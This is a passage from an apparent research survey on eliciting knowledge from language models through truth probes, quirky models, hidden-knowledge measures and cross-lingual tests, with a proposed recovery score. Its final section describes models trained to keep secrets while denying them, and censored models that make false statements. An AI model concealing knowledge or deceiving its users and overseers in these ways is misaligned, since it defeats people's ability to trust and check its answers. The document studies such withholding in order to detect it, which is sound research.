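*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a partial remedy of grouping similar hidden states and normalising each group separately, so that a feature like "Banana" no longer stands out. But most later work on truth probes went back to using labels. Tests on language-divergent facts can use labels too, since a researcher can check the facts against a reference work. The difficulty is that a probe trained where the model answers correctly may not work where it answers incorrectly.

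### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen and colleagues built their "quirky" models to study this. They fine-tuned eight open models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 models. The models answer correctly when the prompt names Alice but follow a rule that produces plausible errors when the prompt names Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 12 + 45 = 67 true and 12 + 45 = 57 false.

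The team trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and then applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's answer coincide, so a probe could learn to track either one. Bob's prompts reveal which one it has learned. The team measured the result as

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on his own prompts and scored against the correct labels. On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.89. The best method, which uses the hidden states for both possible answers together, recovered 89% of the difference between floor and ceiling.

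A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. This imitates a situation where people can check only the easy answers. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, which is 75% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but some probes on late layers tracked Bob's answers instead. The team therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over chance was at least 95% of its best. This rule uses only the kind of data the probe was trained on, so it would also work where nobody knows the right answers.

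Bob's hidden states were missing very little information about the truth. When the team trained a probe on Bob's own prompts with the correct labels, it reached 0.862 in the last layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. So most of the loss came from using a probe in conditions it wasn't trained on.

CCS recovered 54% in the harder test. Because it needs no labels, the team could also train it on all the questions, including Bob's, but it then recovered only 15%. Its advantage was that it rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers. A CCS probe that worked well on Alice's prompts usually worked on Bob's too, which was less reliably true of probes trained with labels.

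### Chinese in the role of Bob

Language-divergent facts offer a natural version of this experiment. English corresponds to Alice, since the model answers correctly in English, and Chinese corresponds to Bob. A researcher would train a probe on true and false statements in English, then test it on Chinese statements about facts the model gets right only in English. If the probe scored "Ottawa" above "Toronto" as Canada's capital, it would have recovered the correct answer that the model failed to give in Chinese.

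In one of Mallen and colleagues' question sets, Bob makes an error similar to LLaMA2's when it names Canada's largest city as its capital. He says that a city is a regional capital if it is the largest in its region. But the models hardly learned this rule. The floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, which left almost nothing for a probe to recover.

The parallel is imperfect because "Alice" and "Bob" are single words in otherwise identical prompts, whereas switching to Chinese changes every token. If a probe trained on English fails on the Chinese sentence about Ottawa, the model may not represent the fact when it reads Chinese, or its Chinese hidden states may just represent truth differently. Testing the probe on Chinese statements about facts the model gets right in both languages would help to separate these explanations. If the AUROC is 0.95 on those facts and 0.55 on facts the model gets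 right only in English, the change of language alone doesn't explain the failure.

It may be better to train the probe in Chinese, on facts the model gets right in Chinese, and then test it in Chinese on facts the model gets right only in English. This keeps the language the same, and the training set still has no examples in which the truth and the model's answer differ. But the training and test facts are no longer comparable. Mallen and colleagues could ask the same kind of question for Alice and for Bob, whereas the facts a model gets wrong in Chinese are probably more obscure than those it gets right. So the 75% recovered when going from easy questions to hard ones is a fairer comparison than the 89%.

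The two cases also differ in what the model has to compute. To apply Bob's rule for addition, the model practically has to work out the correct sum first, so that sum is bound to be active while it gives the wrong answer. LLaMA2 doesn't have to retrieve "Ottawa" before answering "Toronto". This difference can't fully explain the good results, because probes also did well where Bob's rule ignores the truth. For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob answers according to whether it lies east of Greenwich, and the best method still recovered 92%. But all these models had been trained on Alice's correct answers as well as Bob's wrong ones, often to the same kind of prompt, whereas nobody has similarly trained LLaMA2 to represent Canada's capital in Chinese.

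In four of the 12 sets, the question is about what Bob thinks, for example whether he thinks someone wrote a certain book. A model that gives Bob's mistaken opinion is, in a sense, answering correctly, and could easily represent the truth separately. The Chinese question, however, is about Canada, not about anyone's beliefs.

Mallen and colleagues doubt that their result fully extends to ordinary models, because they changed their models only slightly and the new behaviour didn't have to compete with much else for the models' capacity. An ordinary model can imitate a great many people, and they think it implausible that in most contexts it represents what Jennifer Aniston, for example, would answer. If a model treats English and Chinese writers somewhat like different characters, the answer it gives in English may likewise be missing from its hidden states when the question is in Chinese.

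They also tried to detect that something unusual is going on without recovering the answer. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new set of scores was from the usual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. The method would be difficult to use across languages, because a detector fitted to English would probably flag almost any Chinese prompt as unusual, whether or not the model answers it correctly. The reference data would therefore have to be in Chinese as well.

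### Answers a model can rank but not give

Quirky models have only two answers to choose from. Gekhman and colleagues instead used open questions and measured knowledge by *K*, the fraction of right–wrong answer pairs that a scoring method ranks correctly. A fact's full score is the average of *K* over all its phrasings.

They call a scoring method external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

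The team tested this on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. These questions are hard to guess and have one clear answer. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers, used another model to mark them, and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up. They tried three external methods: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "correct" when asked to judge the answer. The internal method was a linear probe.

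One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. There were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, so there were eight ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer ranked higher in three pairs when ranked by probability, in five when the model was asked to judge the answers, and in all eight when ranked by the probe.

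The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external method was always asking the model to judge. In Llama this was nearly as good as the probe, so a follow-up question could recover most of what the probe found.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer first even though it never appeared among the samples. Luck can explain few of these cases, because the models gave more than 200 different wrong answers to a typical question about a spouse.

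A more worrying possibility is that the probe favours names the model recognises, whether or not they answer the question. The reference answers come from a database of real people and companies, while some of the sampled wrong answers were probably invented names. The probe's training reduces this risk only partly. For each training question, the team contrasted the model's own correct answer with a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common and so also encourages odd names. A good check would be to include the answer to a different question among the candidates, such as the spouse of someone else in the data set, and see how often the probe ranks it first.

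### Whether a translation counts as a paraphrase

Gekhman and colleagues' definition averages over all paraphrases of a question, but they tested only one phrasing of each question to limit costs. Their example paraphrases are all in English. If a Chinese translation also counts as a paraphrase, it is doubtful that the capital of Canada is hidden knowledge.

Suppose there is one right answer and four wrong ones. The model gives the right answer the highest probability when asked in English, so *K* = 1. When asked in Chinese, it ranks the right answer above only one of the wrong ones, so *K* = 0.25. The average is 0.625. A probe that ranks every pair correctly in both languages scores 1, which looks like clear evidence of hidden knowledge.

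But the definition requires the probe to beat every external method. One such method is to have the model translate the Chinese question into English and then use the probabilities of the English answers. This uses only the model's outputs, and the definition doesn't seem to rule it out. If the translation is good, this method also scores 1, so the probe can't beat it. On this reading, English-only facts are almost never hidden, because the model's English outputs already reveal them.

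If only Chinese phrasings count, and external methods must use the Chinese question as it stands, a fact the model gets right only in English can count as hidden. It is hidden if a probe on the Chinese hidden states ranks the answers better than the Chinese probabilities do, and better than the model does when asked in Chinese to judge them. This narrower definition suits a test of elicitation methods, because such a test has to withhold the English question anyway. The only requirement is to describe the fact as hidden in Chinese, rather than hidden in general.

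Some of the answers that never appeared in the original experiment's 1,000 English samples may be to questions about people and companies that are better documented in other languages. If so, one of these models might have answered right away in Polish or Japanese, and the knowledge that seemed deeply hidden would be a language-divergent fact. Repeating the 1,000-sample experiment in several languages would show how common this is.

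### Probes that cross languages

A probe trained on English can work in Chinese only if the model represents truth in similar ways in both languages. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this indirectly in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, translating 1,496 true and false statements about the locations of cities into 15 languages and training a separate probe for each. On Gemma-7B, the probes were right 99% of the time in English, French and German, 93% in Russian, 76% in Chinese and Hindi, and 54% in Oriya. The directions the probes found were similar among widely used languages and much less so for others. In one set of results, for hotel review sentiment, the German and French directions had cosine similarities above 0.6 with the English direction in most layers, while those for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya mostly stayed below 0.3.

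The team didn't test any probe in a language other than the one it was trained on, so the similarities only hint that transfer might work. Some accuracies are also odd. For the smallest model, Qwen-0.5B, the Burmese probe was right only 33% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This probably happened because the data contain a true and a false statement about each city. A probe that memorises that a statement about Lyon was true will get the matching false statement wrong. Anyone who trains a probe on such pairs should put both statements in the training data or both in the test data.

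In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) built a detector of false answers that combines statistics from 32 layers with several classifiers, so it is much more elaborate than a linear probe. They used Gemini to translate two English question-and-answer datasets into French, Bangla and Amharic. The table shows the detector's AUROC on Mistral-7B, multiplied by 100, with the best earlier method's score in brackets.

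| Language | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4 (95.4) | 98.3 (85.1) |
| French | 96.2 (92.1) | 95.5 (81.3) |
| Bangla | 89.1 (78.4) | 87.6 (69.2) |
| Amharic | 78.5 (62.3) | 75.8 (54.1) |

As in Li and colleagues' study, the results are worse for languages that are rarer in the model's training data. Alvi and colleagues describe their results as generalisation without fine-tuning for each language. They did leave the language model unchanged, but they don't make clear whether the detector learned only from English examples. The near-perfect scores in English also need some caution, because the right answers in TriviaQA are reference answers and the wrong ones come from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. The detector might therefore pick up differences in style.

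The other study, *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026), gives clearer evidence about transfer. It trained linear probes on either Hindi or English and tested them on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in India type. A program made the Hinglish by replacing up to about 40% of the nouns, verbs and similar words in Hindi text with English ones from a dictionary. Across three models and two token positions, the English-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.939, and the Hindi-trained ones did better in every case, with 0.939 to 0.991. That difference isn't surprising, since most of each sentence was still Hindi.

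In this study, every question came with a passage that contained the answer, so a correct reply shows that the model can read the passage, not that it has stored the fact. The labels are also a problem. Mistral answered 61% of the English questions correctly but fewer than 1% of the Hindi ones (17 out of 2,242). A program marked each reply by the words it shared with the reference answer, so a correct English reply to a Hindi question would have counted as wrong. If many replies were like this, the Hindi probes may have learned to detect the language of the reply. Even if few were, an estimate based on 17 correct replies is very uncertain.

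Neither study selected facts that the model gets right in one language and wrong in the other. Alvi and colleagues reused the English labels for every translation without checking what the model would answer. Singh compared accuracy in Hindi and English but didn't use the comparison to choose test items. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a truth probe works on facts that a model is known to get right in one language and wrong in another.

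A probe's good average results across languages don't show that it recovers facts the model gets wrong outside English, because facts the model gets right in both languages may account for most of those results. Suppose 80% of the facts in a Chinese test set are ones the model gets right in both languages, and 20% are ones it gets right only in English. If a probe ranks the right answer above a wrong one 95% of the time for the first group but performs at chance for the second, its average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, which would look like successful transfer.

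### Recognising an answer and producing one

Truth probes have an easier task than the model does when it answers a question. To produce "Ottawa" in Chinese, the model has to give the right word a higher probability than anything else it could write. The probe only has to compare a few candidates supplied by the researcher, one of which is right. With two candidates, random guessing would be right half the time.

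The supplied answer also gives the model another way to reach the fact. The Chinese question alone may not lead the model to Ottawa, but once the Chinese word for Ottawa is in the text, the model may retrieve the fact that it is Canada's capital. Calderon and colleagues found something similar with reversed questions about facts such as the Oasis gig, where models could pick out answers they couldn't produce. So a probe that reads a supplied answer can succeed even in non-retrieval cases, where the fact was never active during the original run.

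Even the script of the supplied answer could matter. Writing "Ottawa" in Latin letters in a Chinese sentence might help the model use what it learned in English, as borrowed names did in Piratla and colleagues' experiments. The candidate answers in a test of Chinese should therefore be in Chinese too.

A researcher would have to probe the hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer appears, to find out what was active during the original run. An ordinary truth probe can't do this because there is no statement to classify yet. A probe with one output per possible answer could, but it would need training examples for each answer. This is feasible for continents, which many countries share, but not for capitals, since the only training example for "Ottawa" would be Canada, the country being tested. The linear shortcut of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem by using the model's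 vocabulary to turn the hidden state into a word.

Someone who doesn't know the answer also needs a way to generate candidates. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model and used the probe to pick one. The table gives the average accuracy over their three models, in per cent.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2 |
| Most common of 1,000 answers | 22.0 |
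| Answer with the highest probability | 22.3 |
| Answer the probe ranks first | 23.7 |
| Answer the probe ranks first, with the reference answer added | 32.0 |

The probe alone improved accuracy by only 2.5 points. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised accuracy by another 8.3 points, but that requires already having the answer.

For English-only facts, the shortage of candidates may be less severe. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time in Chinese, a hundred samples have a more than 99% chance of including it, and a good probe could then pick it out. If the model gives the right answer only once in 10,000 times, 1,000 samples have a less than 10% chance of including it. A researcher could instead give the probe a long list of cities in Chinese, compiled without using the model or the right answer. This would be practical for capitals, where a few hundred names would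 be enough, but much harder for authors or spouses.

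## How a test on language-divergent facts would be run and scored

This test is a proposal, but most of its parts come from published experiments. The most similar one is *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and measures what share it also judges correctly in another language. The paper also fits a probe for each language on half of the claims and scores it on the other half, to see whether the information is present in the hidden states before the model answers. These results cover the claims as a whole, but a test of elicitation methods needs a separate score for the claims the model gets wrong.

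### The steps of the test

The researcher chooses an open model and a target language, say Chinese, and asks about each fact repeatedly in English and in that language to find the facts the model answers consistently. The researcher then uses facts the model gets right in both languages for training, facts it gets right only in English for the test, and facts it gets wrong in both as controls. Facts it gets right only in English are scarce. They made up 7.8% of Gemma 4-31B's results on the regional questions that Romanou and colleagues collected, and some of those were lucky guesses.

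If the method is a truth probe, the researcher writes two Chinese statements for each training fact, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer that the model itself has produced. Gekhman and colleagues give two reasons for building the training data this way. First, a model usually assigns low probability to invented wrong answers, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect probability instead of truth. Second, if the training set includes questions the model can't answer, most of the wrong answers in the set will come from those questions. The probe may then learn to detect whether the model can answer a question, which doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. The team didn't check whether either problem arises in practice, but avoiding both takes little effort. About 250 questions per kind of fact worked nearly as well as 500.

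The training and test facts must not overlap, even indirectly. For questions about spouses, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question.

The method being tested must choose between two Chinese statements about a fact the model gets right only in English, such as one naming Ottawa as Canada's capital and one naming Toronto. The wrong option is always the answer the model gives most often in Chinese. In the training facts, the right answer was the one to which the model assigned higher probability, so a probe could score perfectly by following probability. On the test facts, that probe would choose the wrong option almost every time. Prompting and steering methods can be tuned on the same training facts and must choose between the same two options.

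### The recovery score

The recovery score is

R = (M − B) / (E − B),

where M is the accuracy of the method in Chinese, B is the baseline accuracy (what the model achieves in Chinese without the method) and E is the model's accuracy in English. It has the same form as the share recovered that Mallen and colleagues used. A method that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the model's English answers scores 1. A score well above 1 would be suspicious, because the method would be finding answers that the model doesn't give even in English.

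All three accuracies have to come from choosing between the same two options, since models can often pick out an answer they can't produce. Suppose that in English, the model picks the right option 95% of the time for every fact. In Chinese, it does so 65% of the time for three fifths of the facts and 2.5% of the time for the rest, which averages 40%. The method is right 80% of the time. If the model instead answers each question 101 times and the researcher takes the majority choice, the model gets nearly all of the first group right in Chinese and nearly all of the second wrong. The baseline rises to 60%, and accuracy in English rises to almost 100%.

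| Baseline | B | E | M | R | R for tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 40% | 95% | 80% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Majority of 101 answers | 60% | 100% | 80% | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The method is the same in both rows, but nearly a third of its score disappears when the baseline includes repeated asking.

The last column shows a weakness in the formula. Because the model favours the wrong option, the baseline can easily fall below 50%, and random guessing then gets a positive score. With a baseline of 20% and an English accuracy of 100%, guessing would score 0.375. The baseline should therefore be the majority vote or 50%, whichever is higher.

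R also becomes unreliable when the gap between B and E is small. In Mallen and colleagues' questions about book authors, the floor and the ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the share recovered ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 depending on the method. With 150 test facts and a method that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error on M is about 6 points. This makes R uncertain by about 0.16 if the gap is 40 points and 0.64 if it is 10 points, before counting the errors in B and E.

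### Answers from outside the model

A method could score well by adding information that the model doesn't have. To check for this, the researcher applies the method to facts on which the model gives scattered wrong answers in both languages. It should be right on only slightly more than half of these, because the model may recognise a few answers that it can't produce. If the method is right on 80% of the English-only facts and 75% of the facts the model gets wrong in both languages, little of its success depends on what the model knows in English.

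The risk is greatest for methods that use a second model to describe the first model's hidden states in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained the second model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. They then gave it hidden states from a first model that had not been trained on those facts. Two versions of the second model still named the right food 38% and 45% of the time. There were at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains part of this, but the rest must have come from the second model's own training. When only the first model had been trained on the facts, both versions scored zero.

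The same team compared readers with a model given only the question's text. On ordinary facts, such as a country's currency, the better reader for Llama 3 averaged 64%, and so did Llama 3 when given no hidden states. A method that uses a reader should therefore have to beat the same reader given only the Chinese question.

For the same reason, the test should not allow an outside translator, or any English text in the method's input. A strong translation model has learned the capital of Canada and might correct an error about it while translating. The model under test may translate the question itself, but that should count as a baseline. English may still appear in a method's output, as when the logit lens shows "Ottawa". The researcher can match that word to the Chinese option using a list of names prepared beforehand and used only for scoring.

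### What a probe learns by itself

Even if nothing comes from outside, the probe may have learned something other than truth from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this danger while studying probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a model's representations of words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label for a control task and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the language connects a word with its label, so a probe can do well on this task only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

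A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control. It could have memorised most of the answers, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model's representations.

If a probe memorises anything in this test, it would most likely be the names of answers. Columbia Records is the right record label for many musicians, so a probe might learn that statements ending in "Columbia Records" are usually true. As a control, the researcher can assign each name a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If it can predict them for new statements with the same names, it is able to memorise names, so a simpler probe would be safer, or the test should use only names that didn't appear in training.

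A second control shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict from a hidden state whether the model would succeed. Success rates differed by position in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting the position alone. Shuffling the labels among the states at each position kept every position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual questions. The real probes beat probes trained on shuffled labels by 0.284 in AUROC on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For facts, the researcher would shuffle the labels among all statements that end in the same name. If the real probe did no better than one trained on shuffled labels, it would have learned only which names are usually right.

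*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because random labels make the task unnatural, and the best possible model for it is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representations too, and a high score may only mean that names are easy to read from the hidden states. It seems best to treat low selectivity as a warning about the probe and not to subtract the control score from R.

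### Another model's hidden states

The Chinese statements themselves might reveal the right answers, for instance if the right options tend to be official names and the wrong ones nicknames. The researcher can check this by training the same kind of probe on a second model's hidden states for the same statements.

In a similar comparison, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detected whether one model knew the answer was also mostly right about the other.

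The probes were trained on all the questions but scored only on those where the two models' results differed. In all nine comparisons on factual questions, probes that read a model's own hidden states predicted its results better than outside probes, which read another model's hidden states. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. If the probes had been trained only on the disagreements, an outside probe could have succeeded by predicting the opposite of the result for the model it read.

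The second model might correctly name Ottawa as the capital in Chinese, so its success on all the facts would prove little. The useful comparison is on facts that the first model gets right only in English and the second gets wrong in both languages. If the second model's hidden states also favour the right answer on these facts, the wording probably reveals it. The first model's advantage could be larger than in Ashuach and colleagues' experiment, which involved predicting whether a model would be right, a different task from choosing between two answers. But if the advantage is just as small, the researcher would need several thousand facts to measure it.

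### New relations and new languages

A probe trained on capitals and authors should also be tested on a kind of fact that was not in its training data, such as record labels. Otherwise a high score might reflect a pattern that works for only one kind of fact, such as picking the less famous of two cities. Holding out each kind of fact in turn for testing, and training on the rest, makes good use of a small collection.

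Testing in a new language, such as Korean, would show whether the method carries over between languages. *CrossHallu* (2026) studied signals inside models that indicate false answers, and found that these signals generally carried over better between subject areas than between English and Arabic. It is better to change the relation and the language separately before changing both together, because a failure after changing both at once would be hard to interpret. A method that fails in Korean can still elicit knowledge in Chinese, but anyone who wanted to use it in Korean would have to retrain it.

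### Facts the model steadily gets wrong in English

On English-only facts, the truth and the model's English answer are the same, so even a perfect score doesn't show which of them the method is reporting. To separate them, the researcher needs facts that the model consistently gets wrong in English. Suppose a model almost always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, in both English and Chinese. If the method reports what the model believes, it should choose "Sydney" over "Canberra". If it chooses "Canberra", it is probably relying on something other than the model's belief. For example, a probe that preferred the less famous of two cities would get the capitals of both Canada and Australia right without using any knowledge of either country.

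Together, the two kinds of fact separate three things a method might be following.

| What the method follows | Canada (right only in English) | Australia (wrong in both) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the model finds most probable in Chinese | Toronto | Sydney |
| The answer the model gives in English | Ottawa | Sydney |
| The truth, from some other source | Ottawa | Canberra |

The researcher should report how often the method returns the model's own answer on these false-belief facts. If a method is right on 80% of the English-only facts but gives the true answer instead of the model's on 70% of the false-belief facts, its 80% recovery score is weak evidence about what the model knows.

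Existing tests tend to leave these facts out. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers. It discards questions where that answer is false, because it studies knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a role. This control needs those discarded questions, but someone would have to check them by hand, because a consistent answer marked wrong may be right if the reference answer is mistaken or out of date.

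Some evidence suggests that truth probes follow a model's beliefs even when those beliefs are false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of generated documents that supported a false claim, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Ordinary truth probes then tended to classify the false claim as true and the correct one as false, for most kinds of claim except the most absurd. A probe that did the same with false beliefs that arose naturally would choose the false answer, "Sydney".

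But the probes gave similar results when the researchers only asserted the false claim in a persuasive prompt. Models that had only been prompted often abandoned the claim when challenged, while those trained on documents mostly kept it. So a probe may detect what the model accepts for the moment. In a stricter experiment on a smaller model, probes trained to tell true claims from false ones, including implanted ones, classified most of the implanted claims as false. The team warns that this need not mean the model disbelieved them, since the generated documents also contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The test proposed here should therefore keep false-belief facts out of the probe's training data, where the probe could learn to spot them by some such side effect.

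### When the model holds both answers

The control is valid only if a model that says "Sydney" believes it and has no other answer. The model might also say "Canberra" in Indonesian, or after reasoning for a while. A method that chose "Canberra" would then be eliciting an answer the model already has, and the control would wrongly count against the method.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied models that hold conflicting answers within one language. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia applied truth probes to wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way. The probes were poor at separating these answers from right ones but much better at predicting whether the model would retract its answer, which it did at most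 about a quarter of the time. Steering the hidden states towards disbelief made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and steering towards belief almost stopped retractions. The probes therefore seem to detect a momentary belief that affects what the model does next and can conflict with its stored knowledge.

This also matters for the main test, because a low R can't distinguish a probe that reads nothing from one that correctly reads a momentary belief. If LLaMA2 momentarily believes "Toronto" when answering in Chinese, a probe that returns "Toronto" may be reading that belief correctly, even though it fails to recover what the model knows in English.

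To limit the problem, the researcher could ask about each false-belief fact in several languages and wordings, with and without reasoning, and keep only the facts for which the right answer almost never appears. *Did you lie?* (2026) advises against changing a belief while checking it. Starting the reply with "The answer is" is probably harmless, but starting it with part of an answer may not be. The paper also notes that different beliefs can produce identical behaviour, so repeated questioning cannot prove that the model has only one answer.

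The opposite result can also mislead. A method might choose "Sydney" because the sentence sounds plausible, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. If the same method also chooses "Ottawa" over "Toronto", this explanation is less convincing, since the model finds "Toronto" more probable in Chinese. The test therefore needs both sets of facts.

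### Separate scores for each kind of failure

A single R for all English-only facts would depend heavily on the mix of failure types. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a method recovers 0.9 of the late-loss cases, where the right answer was active, and 0.1 of the non-retrieval cases, where it never was. If the gap between B and E is the same in both groups, R is 0.42 for a model with 40% late-loss cases and 0.26 for a model with 20%. The method would look much worse on the second model, although its recovery rate for each type of case is the same in both models.

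The researcher should therefore report R separately for late-loss and non-retrieval cases, and give a third score for unsteady facts, which come from the questions the selection rule rejects. The researcher should sort the cases with a tool other than the method under test.

A method that only reads active answers should recover most late-loss cases and almost no non-retrieval cases, and its low score on the second group would not be a fault. If a method recovers both groups equally well, it is probably making the model retrieve the fact anew. A prompt or a recall vector is meant to do this, but a probe that reads supplied answers can do it by accident. If the method is supposed to read only the original computation, success on non-retrieval cases is a reason to check again for leaks and for cases sorted into the wrong group.

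A method could also do better on non-retrieval cases than on late-loss cases. This might happen if it helps the model find "Ottawa" but doesn't change the last layers, which could still make the answer wrong. Repairing those layers as well would test that explanation. If a method helps only with unsteady facts, and no more than a majority vote does, then it has no advantage over asking the model the same question several times, and it takes more work.

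If recovery is low in all three groups, the researcher should check whether the method works in Chinese, using new facts that the model gets right in both languages. If the method does well on those facts but fails on the three groups, it is probably repeating the answer the model would have given anyway.

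## Test cases in which models are trained to withhold

LLaMA2's answer "Toronto" is an accident, but AI safety researchers also worry about deliberate withholding, where a model knows a fact but doesn't state it because training or a goal favours concealing it. For test cases, researchers have either trained models to keep a secret or used models whose developers had already trained them to avoid certain subjects.

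### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. They did this in three settings:

- **A secret word.** The model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from 300 conversations full of hints.
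- **An encoded instruction.** The model receives an ordinary request along with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for instance by replying in Polish, but won't reveal it.
- **The user's gender.** The model gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender.

To check that the models had learned their secrets, the team gave them tasks they could do well only by using those secrets. The third model, for example, had to choose between two answers when the right one depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as the original models did with the secret written into the prompt.

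The team then asked a smaller model, the auditor, to guess each secret. They told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of an elicitation method. When the exchange was an ordinary request, methods that read hidden states, including the logit lens, made the auditor's guesses more accurate in most settings. Applying the same methods to the original models didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

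When the model was asked directly for the secret, the best methods used only its inputs and outputs. They had the model continue a text instead of answering as an assistant, and the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Reading hidden states helped less in those two settings, and almost no method revealed the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct request without using its secret, so the secret is active in only some runs. Non-retrieval cases pose the same difficulty for a probe.

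The secret word was also hard to elicit because training had suppressed that particular English word. The completion methods worked notably better when the model had to give the word in another language. Training a model to withhold a word can therefore create a language gap by itself, and here the model failed in English.

The results also depend on how narrow the training is. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team trained the secret-word and gender models only on data related to their secrets. This left traces in the hidden states that made reading those states unrealistically effective for finding the secret word. The team then added ten times as much unrelated chat data. But each secret still came from a single round of fine-tuning, and the team warns that secrets acquired more naturally may be spread more widely through a model and harder to read.

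### Models trained to avoid political subjects

Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by using censored Chinese models, which refuse, deflect or make false statements on sensitive subjects. They worked mainly with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters.

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, Falun Gong and Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The larger Qwen model answered each question five times. Another model scored the answers for accuracy, with 0 for a false answer, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct one. The team kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune the methods and 90 to test them. Because a refusal scores 50, this selection favours questions the model answers falsely over questions it refuses. The team wanted to study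 honesty, and expected a method that only stops refusals to do very well on questions the model always refuses.

The team got reference facts by asking each question 20 times of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. They kept claims that appeared in at least three answers and had another model check them. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For the question of what led to Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, the reference facts include his part in drafting Charter 08, a manifesto calling for democratic freedoms.

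Each Qwen model then answered every test question ten times. A fact counts as recovered if more of the ten answers state it correctly than contradict it. The table shows the percentage of facts recovered and, in brackets, the percentage contradicted more often than stated.

| Method | Qwen3, 32 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 (22.2) | 26.5 (43.8) |
| Instruction to be honest | 76.1 (19.6) | 26.9 (42.0) |
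| Steering vector | 84.9 (9.9) | 39.5 (37.0) |
| Truthful answers to other questions in the prompt | 85.9 (8.3) | 49.7 (37.9) |
| Training on unrelated honesty data | 77.3 (16.6) | 73.2 (20.2) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8 (0.8) | 97.8 (0.8) |

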